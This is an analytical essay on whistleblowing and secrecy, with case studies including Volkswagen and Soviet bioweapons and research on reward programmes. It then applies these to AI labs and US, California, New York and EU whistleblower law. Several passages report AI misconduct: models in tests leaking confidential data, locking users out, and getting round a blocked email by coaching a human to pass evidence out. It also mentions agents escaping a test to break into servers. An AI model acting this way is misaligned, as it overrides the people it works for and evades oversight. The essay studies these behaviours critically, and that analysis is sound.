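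Engineers raised the matter again in 2012, when they suspected that the software was causing parts to fail. Two senior managers each told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. The engineers then improved the software so that it checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, since nobody steers a car on rollers. Some objected to this too, again to more senior managers, but none of the engineers' objections reached a regulator.

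Outsiders discovered the problem by testing the cars on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from three diesel cars. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and spent the next 17 months giving California officials false explanations. The officials kept asking questions, ran their own tests and threatened not to approve the next year's models.

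On August 18, 2015, Volkswagen managers approved a script for continuing the deception in a meeting with the officials. The next day, an employee finally helped the officials by ignoring the script and revealing that the cars treated emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted using the software on September 3, and the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* made the affair public on September 18. In November, the company still denied that its larger engines contained illegal software, but its subsidiary Audi conceded within weeks that they did.

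The secret had lasted nine years, and the cars had been on American roads for about seven of them. At least dozens of people probably knew by the end, since about 40 employees deleted documents as the admission approached. Their silence was not surprising, because with 40 insiders and the FBI rate, Grimes's formula gives only an 8 percent chance of a leak in nine years. After the admission, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty & Pay $4.3 Billion*, and its total costs later passed €33 billion. Euronews (2025) reported that a German court convicted four former managers in May 2025, almost ten years after the admission.

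The researchers needed only some cars and a road, which is the most discouraging part of the case for AI. Nobody can buy a model that a lab uses only internally, so an equivalent test would need the lab's permission or a legal right of access. The Californian officials could also refuse to let Volkswagen sell its new cars, which gave the company a strong reason to answer them. A threat to block sales would mean little to a lab that wasn't planning to sell the model.

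### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its secret work on them, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated that over 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its peak.

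In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Evidence of the accident emerged long before anyone admitted to it. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade.

The decisive evidence came from an insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. He described the programme's scale, and the British and American governments pressed Moscow about it privately. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty. Alibek moved to the United States the same year and gave the public a much fuller account in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*.

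The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for over 15 years. For 60,000 people, and with his lowest estimate of the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year, Grimes's formula gives an even chance of exposure after about three years and a 96 percent chance after 15. The Soviet state could do far more than a company to keep people quiet, because it controlled their travel, their post and the press, and could imprison them. It also told many staff only what their own job required, so far fewer than 60,000 people understood the whole programme.

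No American lab has such powers over its staff, so we can learn little from the Soviet case about how long a lab could keep a secret. But the case does show how much outsiders can depend on an insider's explanation. They were still unsure after sixty-six deaths, and a senior scientist largely settled the question by explaining what the institutes were for. An AI incident could be equally ambiguous until somebody from inside the lab explained it. Disclosure to officials doesn't necessarily end a secret either, since the governments that Pasechnik told kept most of what he said from the public at first.

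### When AI systems do the research

The Soviet programme needed tens of thousands of people, any of whom could defect. AI could remove that weakness by doing these people's work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, makes this argument about political power. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse or raise the alarm. If AI systems could replace them, a few leaders could seize power without their help.

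The same reasoning applies to a lab that conceals a capability. If a project shrinks from 200 people to 20, then under the simpler version of Grimes's formula, each remaining person would have to be about ten times as likely to talk for the secret to be equally at risk. The bystander effect might offset part of the reduction in risk, because each of the 20 would feel more responsible for speaking up. But the lab would choose who stayed, probably the people it trusted most.

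However, AI systems that do the work also see the evidence, and some might report it. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that in tests, the model sometimes locked users out of their systems or emailed the press and the police. It did so when it had access to a computer's command line, found serious wrongdoing by its users and had been told to act boldly.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested what a model would do if the wrongdoer were an AI lab. They made each model an office assistant in a simulated lab and had another AI play its human colleagues. The lab is about to announce that its new model withstands a known method of getting around safeguards, in which a user fills a prompt with examples of the model misbehaving. The lab says the new model withstands 150 examples, but the assistant finds an older test in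 which the new model failed at 15.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised the problem with the head of evaluations, then the team leader and finally the company's leadership, and accepted leadership's assurance that the result was sound. After the launch, the head of evaluations resigned and the folder with the older test disappeared. Claude then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message, so it shared a link to the evidence with Jenny, a nervous junior researcher. It also described how a person could get the information out and helped her word an innocent-sounding question for a channel shared with other labs. She posted the question, and researchers elsewhere asked the company to repeat the test.

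Leaks by the models themselves were rare. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models, and a model sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 9 of the 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did. This count excludes cases like Jenny's, in which a person discloses the information with a model's help.

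Even a low leak rate could add up, because a lab runs many copies of its models. If each of 100 separate sessions had the same 3.5 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 97 percent. A model could also make human insiders more likely to talk by finding, organising and explaining the evidence, which would help with the doubts that Koch's interviewees described.

But there are several reasons not to count on this. Lynch and colleagues deliberately adjusted their scenario to find dramatic behaviour. Opus 4.5, the model that coached Jenny, leaked more often in earlier versions with a more active human go-between, but never in the final 20 runs. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and a real lab's files would rarely contain such clear evidence. A model that mistakes an ordinary disagreement for a cover-up could harm innocent people, and regulators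 who received many false alarms from models would probably start to ignore them.

Developers also treat unauthorised whistleblowing as a fault. In their published rules, OpenAI forbids its models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and Anthropic tells Claude to prefer cautious steps, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. Such rules are reasonable, since few customers would want an assistant that might report them by mistake. But they also mean that a lab can train its models not to report. It can block the models' email and delete their records too, whereas it has much less control over what a former employee says.

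## What makes individual employees report their employer

Companies confess under leniency programmes to escape fines, but an employee who reports their employer often faces no fine and may lose a job, friends and a career. Most people who know about corporate wrongdoing say nothing, so researchers have tried to work out why a few report it and whether laws or money can persuade more people to do so.

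### Who reveals corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew these from shareholder lawsuits against companies with assets above $750 million, excluding suits that a judge dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find who had started the process that exposed the alleged fraud, which was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee most accounts name.

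In about 30 percent of cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who revealed the fraud in most of the other 152 cases.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
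| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Employees exposed more of the frauds than any other group, but still only about 17 percent. That is well below the 40 percent that Ganz and Koch quote for whistleblowers, probably because the two figures cover different kinds of fraud and count different people as whistleblowers. Employees' true share may be somewhat higher, since an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist or a short seller. Journalists matter more in the biggest cases. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share rose to almost a quarter.

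### How much fraud never comes out

Somebody discovered all of these frauds. To estimate how many nobody discovers, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had every reason to look hard at the books. Journalists and short sellers searched the same companies for the next scandal. The estimate takes three steps:

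1. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies did.
2. Afterwards, the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud among those clients.
3. The rate of exposure among Andersen's former clients is therefore the true rate of fraud. Dividing the other companies' rate of exposure by it gives the share of fraud that comes out in normal times.

For example, if fraud were found at 6 percent of Andersen's former clients and 2 percent of other companies, normal scrutiny would be catching a third of fraud.

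The actual comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. It counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. The estimated share of frauds detected ranged from 29 to 52 percent, depending on the definition of fraud. The best estimate was 33 percent, with a confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent.

The first step looks sound, since Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on several measures of suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000. The second can't be strictly true, but if the new auditors missed some fraud, the share that normally comes out is even lower than a third. If the scrutiny merely exposed frauds a little earlier than usual, more frauds should have come out later at other companies than at Andersen's former clients. Dyck and colleagues checked 2004 to 2006 and found no significant difference between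 the groups.

This is better evidence about hidden wrongdoing than the cartel studies have, because it shows what happens when people suddenly look harder. Several people usually know about a fraud, so in the two-thirds of cases that normally stay hidden, the employees who knew either kept quiet or failed to get anyone to act.

### What happens to those who speak

In the earlier study, 10 of the 27 employees who revealed a fraud concealed their identity. Of the 17 whose names came out, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. A lawyer for James Bingham, who had reported Xerox, said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

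Seventeen people is a very small sample. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) followed up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. This American law, which dates from the Civil War and which Congress strengthened in 1986, lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government. The suit stays secret while the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to join it. If the government recovers money, the person who sued normally gets 15 to 30 percent of it.

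According to these lawsuits, companies fired more than a third of the employees who complained, harassed about 16 percent and threatened about 10 percent. Only 21 percent reported no retaliation.

The longer-term results were less grim. Dey and her colleagues found career histories for 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, these people had a new job within about a year, and 52 percent of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones. People whose careers had collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile, however. For a larger group, the researchers used public records to compare each whistleblower with a colleague of the same sex and similar age and position. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7 to 9 percent lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit, a loss of up to $6,500 a year. These figures are rough because they use the median income of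 each person's neighbourhood. The researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces or trouble with the law.

The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover such a loss for 21 years, so on average people who can claim a reward seem able to afford to speak up. Anyone who reports a problem that no reward programme covers has to bear the loss themselves.

### Fear of losing the job

If fear of dismissal keeps employees quiet, making dismissal less costly should lead more of them to report. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in American unemployment benefits, which reduce the income lost with a job but are otherwise unrelated to whistleblowing. After these increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid.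 The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

Legal protection can help too. American employers can generally fire staff for any reason, but many states forbid them to fire someone for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially where states adopted these protections. We can't tell how much of the drop came from whistleblowing and how much from injured workers claiming compensation.

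The evidence on fraud is less encouraging. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron, protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. The share of fraud revelations that came from employees then fell from 18 to 13 percent. Dyck and colleagues suggest that job protection does little for someone whose colleagues shun them, and nothing if the company goes bankrupt. But the share could also have fallen because others were finding more fraud. Auditors had new duties and new worries, and their share rose from 6 to 24 percent in the same period.

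Employees also need to know that they can report and that reporting may lead to action. The US workplace safety regulator used to issue press releases about violators according to a cut-off rule. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses that rule to isolate the effect of publicity. After a press release, tips from employees at nearby sites in the same industry rose by about 15 percent. The rise was larger if the release mentioned the whistleblowing programme or described misconduct that a whistleblower had reported. This is one of the more useful findings in the field because a press release costs almost nothing.

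### Whether money brings out more reports

The False Claims Act mostly applies in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. In the study of 216 frauds, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent of those elsewhere. Three of the employees received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though their cases took between five and ten years.

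Healthcare might differ in other ways. Its staff may be more sensitive to wrongdoing, or its companies may have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what executives do. Dyck and colleagues found that neither regulation nor the number of management layers explained the gap, but they couldn't rule out every other difference between industries.

Dey and colleagues got closer to a real experiment by studying federal appeals court rulings that made False Claims Act suits more lucrative, for example by increasing the damages that whistleblowers could claim. These rulings came at different times in different parts of the United States. After such a ruling, the number of suits in the affected courts rose by 6.9 percent compared with other courts. This effect is modest, but it comes from increasing a reward that already existed. Introducing a reward where there was none might have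 a much larger effect.

The SEC has also paid for information since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, at 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. It received about 4,000 tips in 2015, 30 percent more than in 2012. To test whether rewards improve companies' behaviour, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies that similar state laws already covered. They found that accounting fraud became less likely at the newly exposed companies. Companies seem to have expected the rewards to have some effect. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes research finding that companies that lobbied against the SEC's rewards tended to be worse run and to have weaker compliance programmes.

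Many people still object to rewards, partly because they worry that money attracts false or trivial reports. When extra suits followed the appeals court rulings, the Department of Justice investigated suits in those courts for 36.5 percent longer and joined more of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. False or trivial suits should have failed quickly. In the earlier study, frivolous shareholder suits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere. However, bringing a False Claims Act suit takes a lawyer and a lot of evidence, so a programme that paid for a phone call might attract different people.

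Some also worry that employees will go straight to the authorities when their employer could have fixed the problem sooner. *Environmental governance and whistleblower rewards* attributes much of the resistance to rewards outside the United States to this concern. Dey and her colleagues found that the share of whistleblowers who had complained internally before suing did not fall. In most of the cases they studied, the company had ignored the complaint, and it opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent. These figures make companies look worse than they are, because employees whose complaints led to a proper remedy had no reason to sue and so don't appear in the data.

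A reward that is a share of the penalty could also tempt an employee to wait while the fraud grows. Suppose the penalty grows by 25 percent a year. Waiting a year then raises the expected reward only if the chance that somebody else reports first is below 20 percent, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The False Claims Act encourages employees to report first by barring later suits based on the same facts, and the SEC can reduce the award of someone who delayed unreasonably. But the risk of being second does little to deter an employee who is confident that nobody else will report.

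Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo reviewed the research on American reward programmes in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* and concluded that it mostly contradicts the common objections. Spagnolo is hardly neutral, since he proposed rewards for cartel members in 2004, but other researchers produced the results on false reports and internal complaints. British financial regulators advised Parliament against rewards in 2014, arguing that there was no evidence they increased the number or quality of reports, although the healthcare findings already contradicted this.

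### Money, approval and conscience

Laboratory experiments can separate motives that real cases mix together. Butler and colleagues recruited 471 people and assigned each to either a company or the public. Each company had a manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the law to increase the company's earnings, which benefited the employees but took money from six members of the public. Employees stated in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

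In some sessions, an employee who reported got a $5 reward. In some, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. Sessions also differed in whether the public knew that the manager's crime had cost them money. The table shows the share of employees willing to report.

| | Public unaware of its loss | Public aware of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no faces | 19% | 23% |
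| Reward only | 59% | 21% |
| Faces only | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and faces | 40% | 57% |

Rewards more than doubled reporting in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, where the public knew of its loss but could not respond, rewards made no difference. The researchers could only guess why, but with about 26 employees in each group, one odd result isn't very surprising. The prospect of public judgement tended to reduce reporting when the public didn't know about the harm, perhaps because employees expected to be seen as snitches. The researchers found no sign that money made employees care less about public approval.

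Fining employees who stay silent may work even better than rewarding those who report. In an experiment by Schmolke and Utikal (2016), fines increased reporting the most, but rewards and even a simple instruction to report also increased it. Participants harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than those who were unaffected or profited from it. Employees who own shares in their company would often be among those who profit.

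Participants in laboratory experiments don't lose their careers or have to face a colleague they reported. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, ran an experiment with real colleagues. He phoned 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry, working in 151 schools, and asked them in confidence which colleagues had missed work. He offered some of them money for each absence they reported. He promised some that the ministry would never see their answers, and told others that it might see them and could punish the absentees.

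| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues safe from punishment | 6% reported | 12% reported |
| Colleagues might be punished | 15% reported | 10% reported |

Paying for reports doubled reporting when a report was harmless, but cut it by a third when a report could hurt someone. In later interviews, 42 percent of staff thought it was wrong to report a colleague without payment, and 69 percent thought it was wrong to do so for a reward. The reports were about equally accurate in every group, so money didn't produce false accusations here either.

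The Afghan result is a serious warning about rewards, but it doesn't overturn the American evidence. Fiorin's participants informed on individual colleagues in close communities, whereas a False Claims Act suit targets a company. A reward might therefore work better if the penalty falls on the company rather than on a colleague.

The first column of Fiorin's table shows that when no money was offered, people were more than twice as likely to report if the ministry might act on what they said. Many evidently wanted something done about absenteeism and saw little point in telling a researcher who would do nothing. Fear mattered as well. Three-quarters thought they might face problems for reporting, despite the promise of confidentiality, and these people were about 8 percentage points less likely to report.

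### Paying individuals to break a cartel

In 2006 the economists Cécile Aubert and Patrick Rey and the law professor William Kovacic argued that rewarding individual employees for reporting could break up cartels that leniency for companies could not. A company that reports its own cartel gives up the profits from colluding, but an employee may have only a small share in those profits. A payment too small to persuade the company could therefore be enough to persuade the employee.

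In the earlier two-firm example, keeping quiet was worth 20 to each firm when the chance of being caught was 10 percent. Suppose the authority now offers 10 to any employee who brings it proof, and three employees in one firm have it. The firm has to make silence worth at least 10 to each of them, because any one of them could claim the reward if the others kept quiet. That costs the firm at least 30, which is more than the 20 it gains by keeping quiet.

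Retaliation reduces the amount a firm must pay employees to stay quiet. If reporting would cost an employee 4 in lost earnings, the firm needs to pay each of the three only 6, or 18 in total, and the cartel survives. Firms can also tell fewer people, keep fewer records, and may avoid replacing managers who know about the cartel. The argument could still apply to a single company's secret, because it doesn't require a second firm that might confess.

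In most laboratory tests of rewards for reporting cartels, the participants play firms. Butler and colleagues describe two such tests. In the first, rewards increased reporting but did not lower prices. In the second, a reward for the first participant to report strongly deterred cartels from forming.

Few competition authorities pay individuals who report wrongdoing. South Korea has done so since the early 2000s and has raised its maximum to 3 billion won, roughly $2 million. Britain began in 2008 with up to £100,000 and raised the limit to £250,000 in 2023. The British limit is probably too low to be decisive for a senior manager who might never work in the industry again.

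The United States pays generously for information about fraud but was slow to do the same for cartels. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of December 2020 barred employers from punishing staff and contractors who report criminal price-fixing, but offered no money. In July 2025 the Department of Justice and the US Postal Service launched a programme that pays whistleblowers up to 30 percent of a criminal fine of at least $1 million. The programme relies on the Postal Service's existing power to pay for information, so the crime must have a connection with the post. The first award, of $1 million, went in January 2026 to a person who had reported a scheme involving online auctions of used cars.

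All these programmes pay for evidence that somebody broke the law, so they offer nothing to an employee who has discovered something dangerous that the company can legally keep secret.

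## What AI lab employees can report and what it costs them

Most laws that protect whistleblowers from retaliation cover only reports that somebody broke the law, as do the programmes that pay whistleblowers.

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned a government agency. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about danger, but only from government employees. Federal protections for private employees apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations.

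Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting people who report a danger that breaks no law, or by making it illegal to hide the danger so that ordinary whistleblower law applies. California has done some of both. The table compares the main laws in force.

| Law | What the employee must reasonably believe | Who is protected | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, violations | The lab broke a law, including SB 53 | All employees | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
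| California, dangers | The lab's work poses a danger of catastrophe | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| New York | The employer broke a law or poses a "substantial and specific danger" | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | A supervisor first, then any public body |
| European Union | The lab broke the AI Act | Workers whose contracts fall under EU law | The European AI Office, among others |

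### California's two routes

California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported violations. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gave labs new duties, so employees have more kinds of violations to report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, lists several, including misleading statements about catastrophic risk, breaches of a lab's own published safety framework, and failure to report a critical safety incident on time.

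Employee reporting works fairly well against lies, but a lab's silence is harder to report. If a large lab announced that a model couldn't do something catastrophic that it had done in internal tests, any of the lab's California employees could report the false statement. The summaries that large developers send the state must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so an employee could also report that the lab had left one out. If the lab never made the assessment, the employee would need to find another duty the lab had broken, such as a promise in its framework.

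The second route protects reports of a danger that breaks no law, but the danger has to result from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the full definition. Besides the threshold of 50 victims or a billion dollars of damage, it requires that the model do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
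- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that this leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs, however large, so it might not cover the main danger of Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited software flaws when a user told it to. An employee could argue that nobody meaningfully oversees a model that works alone overnight, but they could lose their job if that argument failed.

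Because of the 50-person threshold, California's danger test wouldn't cover a report from a tester who believes that a model could help someone poison 40 people. But the tester would rarely know whether the number was 40 or 4,000, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

This route is open only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It isn't clear how many people that includes. One kind of critical safety incident is a theft of model weights that causes a loss of property, so everyone who works on information security might count. On a narrower reading, only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks would count. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

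Contractors probably aren't covered under either reading, although some who work full-time for one lab might persuade a court that they are really employees. SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators either, so it wouldn't help someone in the position of Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release.

### What happens after a report

A covered employee can report a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't explicitly protect employees who go public, even in an emergency.

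Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must tell the employee every month what it is doing about the report. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in them. This is a real improvement over Labenz's situation, since he had to find a board member by himself.

SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, which may be easy if only a small team could have written it. An employee can use the reporting channel if they honestly believe there is a danger, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore lose their anonymity and have no legal claim if the company retaliated.

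An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment, according to the statute's text on FindLaw, a legal reference site. The lab must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee considerably, because usually only the lab knows why it acted. The court can also order the lab to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

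California itself can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. A lab with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for counting as large under the law, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

Even a well-protected employee's report might lead to no action. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in if a lab has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. SB 53 therefore does little about employees' expectation that reporting will change nothing, which Ganz and Koch see as the main deterrent to reporting.

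### How SB 53's protections shrank

An early draft of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, found that amendments in early September 2025 limited the new protections to covered employees. The governor's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The California State Assembly recorded that late amendments also dropped the requirement for labs to publish risk assessments of internal models and made the summaries for the state confidential. The amended bill therefore required less disclosure about internal models and protected fewer of the people who could reveal what labs left out.

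Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. He thought that if the law protected too many people, some would use it unfairly. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors and cover reports of any safety hazard. Those industries have trade secrets too, so it isn't obvious why AI needs a narrower rule.

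Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before it has hurt anyone. The Public Press therefore overstates the criticism that the law protects employees almost only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the list of incidents determines which employees are covered and doesn't limit what they can report.

### New York and the European Union

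New York removed the whistleblower rules from its AI law, the RAISE Act. The original act protected employees, contractors and company officers who reported safety concerns, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed an amended version without that section in March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

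This matters less than it seems because New York's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The activity can be legal, and the law sets no minimum number of victims. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and employees can report to any public body, including a member of Congress. It also treats a threat to contact the immigration authorities as retaliation, which could matter to a foreign researcher. A court can order the employer to reinstate the employee, replace lost pay and, if the retaliation was wilful, pay punitive damages.

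The main drawback is that an employee normally has to tell a supervisor first and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Exceptions apply when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. Volkswagen's engineers, whose managers told them to destroy a document about the emissions software, would have had a good case for the second exception. A court can also order an employee to pay the employer's legal costs if it finds the lawsuit baseless.

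In the EU, whistleblower protection depends on reporting a violation of the law. The Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Authorities started enforcing the Act the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Kodama and Chen say this protection covers employees whose contracts fall under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco would usually not qualify, even if the model they work on is sold in Paris.

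The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has a reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. They can remain anonymous, follow their report's progress and answer further questions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says they should hear within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what the Office has done. Kokotajlo considers it typical for a lab to keep a model internal for three to nine months, so a lab could use a dangerous model for much of that time before the employee learned whether anyone had acted.

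### The proposals in Congress

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a national test similar to New York's. It would protect lab employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on the original by covering contractors too. The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also has a whistleblower section.

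The test comes from the law on government employees, where it has been used for decades. Courts consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. According to Sayidali and colleagues, they haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

An employee who reported that a particular model had given a novice working instructions for a nerve agent would probably pass this test, while one who reported a general fear of superintelligence would probably fail. Many of the findings that worry safety researchers fall in between, such as a model that deceives its testers in 2 percent of trials. An employee reporting such a finding would still have to judge how serious it was and hope that regulators understood it, and the lab employees whom Koch's organisation surveyed had doubts about both. A better legal test may help employees judge seriousness, but whether regulators understand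 the reports depends on whom the agencies hire.

The three proposals also protect both internal and external reports, and they stop companies from making employees agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitration. Without such agreements, a lab would find it harder to resolve a retaliation claim out of public view.

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. In late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations over a wider AI safety bill had stalled. That month, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

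*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Congress after the midterm elections, when the defence bill was still pending. Democrats will control both houses from January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Grassley's would have to be reintroduced. It has sponsors from both parties, which gives it a better chance than most in the new Congress.

Sayidali and colleagues support the proposals but argue that they don't yet address every pressure that keeps AI employees quiet, and that Congress could borrow the missing protections from other federal whistleblower laws. Two of the cases they describe suggest how difficult these pressures are to address. In one, an employee risked losing shares worth a fortune. In the other, an employee was dismissed in a way that almost nobody could prove was retaliation.

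### Shares and silence

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to disparage it. If he refused, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares, which he had already earned. He refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

Dey and her colleagues estimated the income that whistleblowers under the False Claims Act lose and the reward they can expect. Two million dollars is about 300 times the largest yearly loss in those estimates and about 14 times the expected reward. Protection against dismissal would not help much if an employee was mainly worried about their shares.

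William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. That September, he told a Senate committee that employees who left would lose all their equity unless they agreed, in effect, not to criticise the company and not to tell anyone that they had signed. Because the second condition kept the agreements secret, an outsider who noticed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI couldn't tell whether they were satisfied or had signed one.

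Saunders and Kokotajlo were among the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published the Right to Warn letter in June 2024. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

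SB 53 meets some of these demands. It requires large labs to have an anonymous reporting channel, though only inside the company, and it bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The Public Press notes that the law doesn't mention the loss of shares that Saunders described. An employee who lost shares for going to the Attorney General could probably argue retaliation, but would have a much weaker case if they lost them for speaking to a newspaper.

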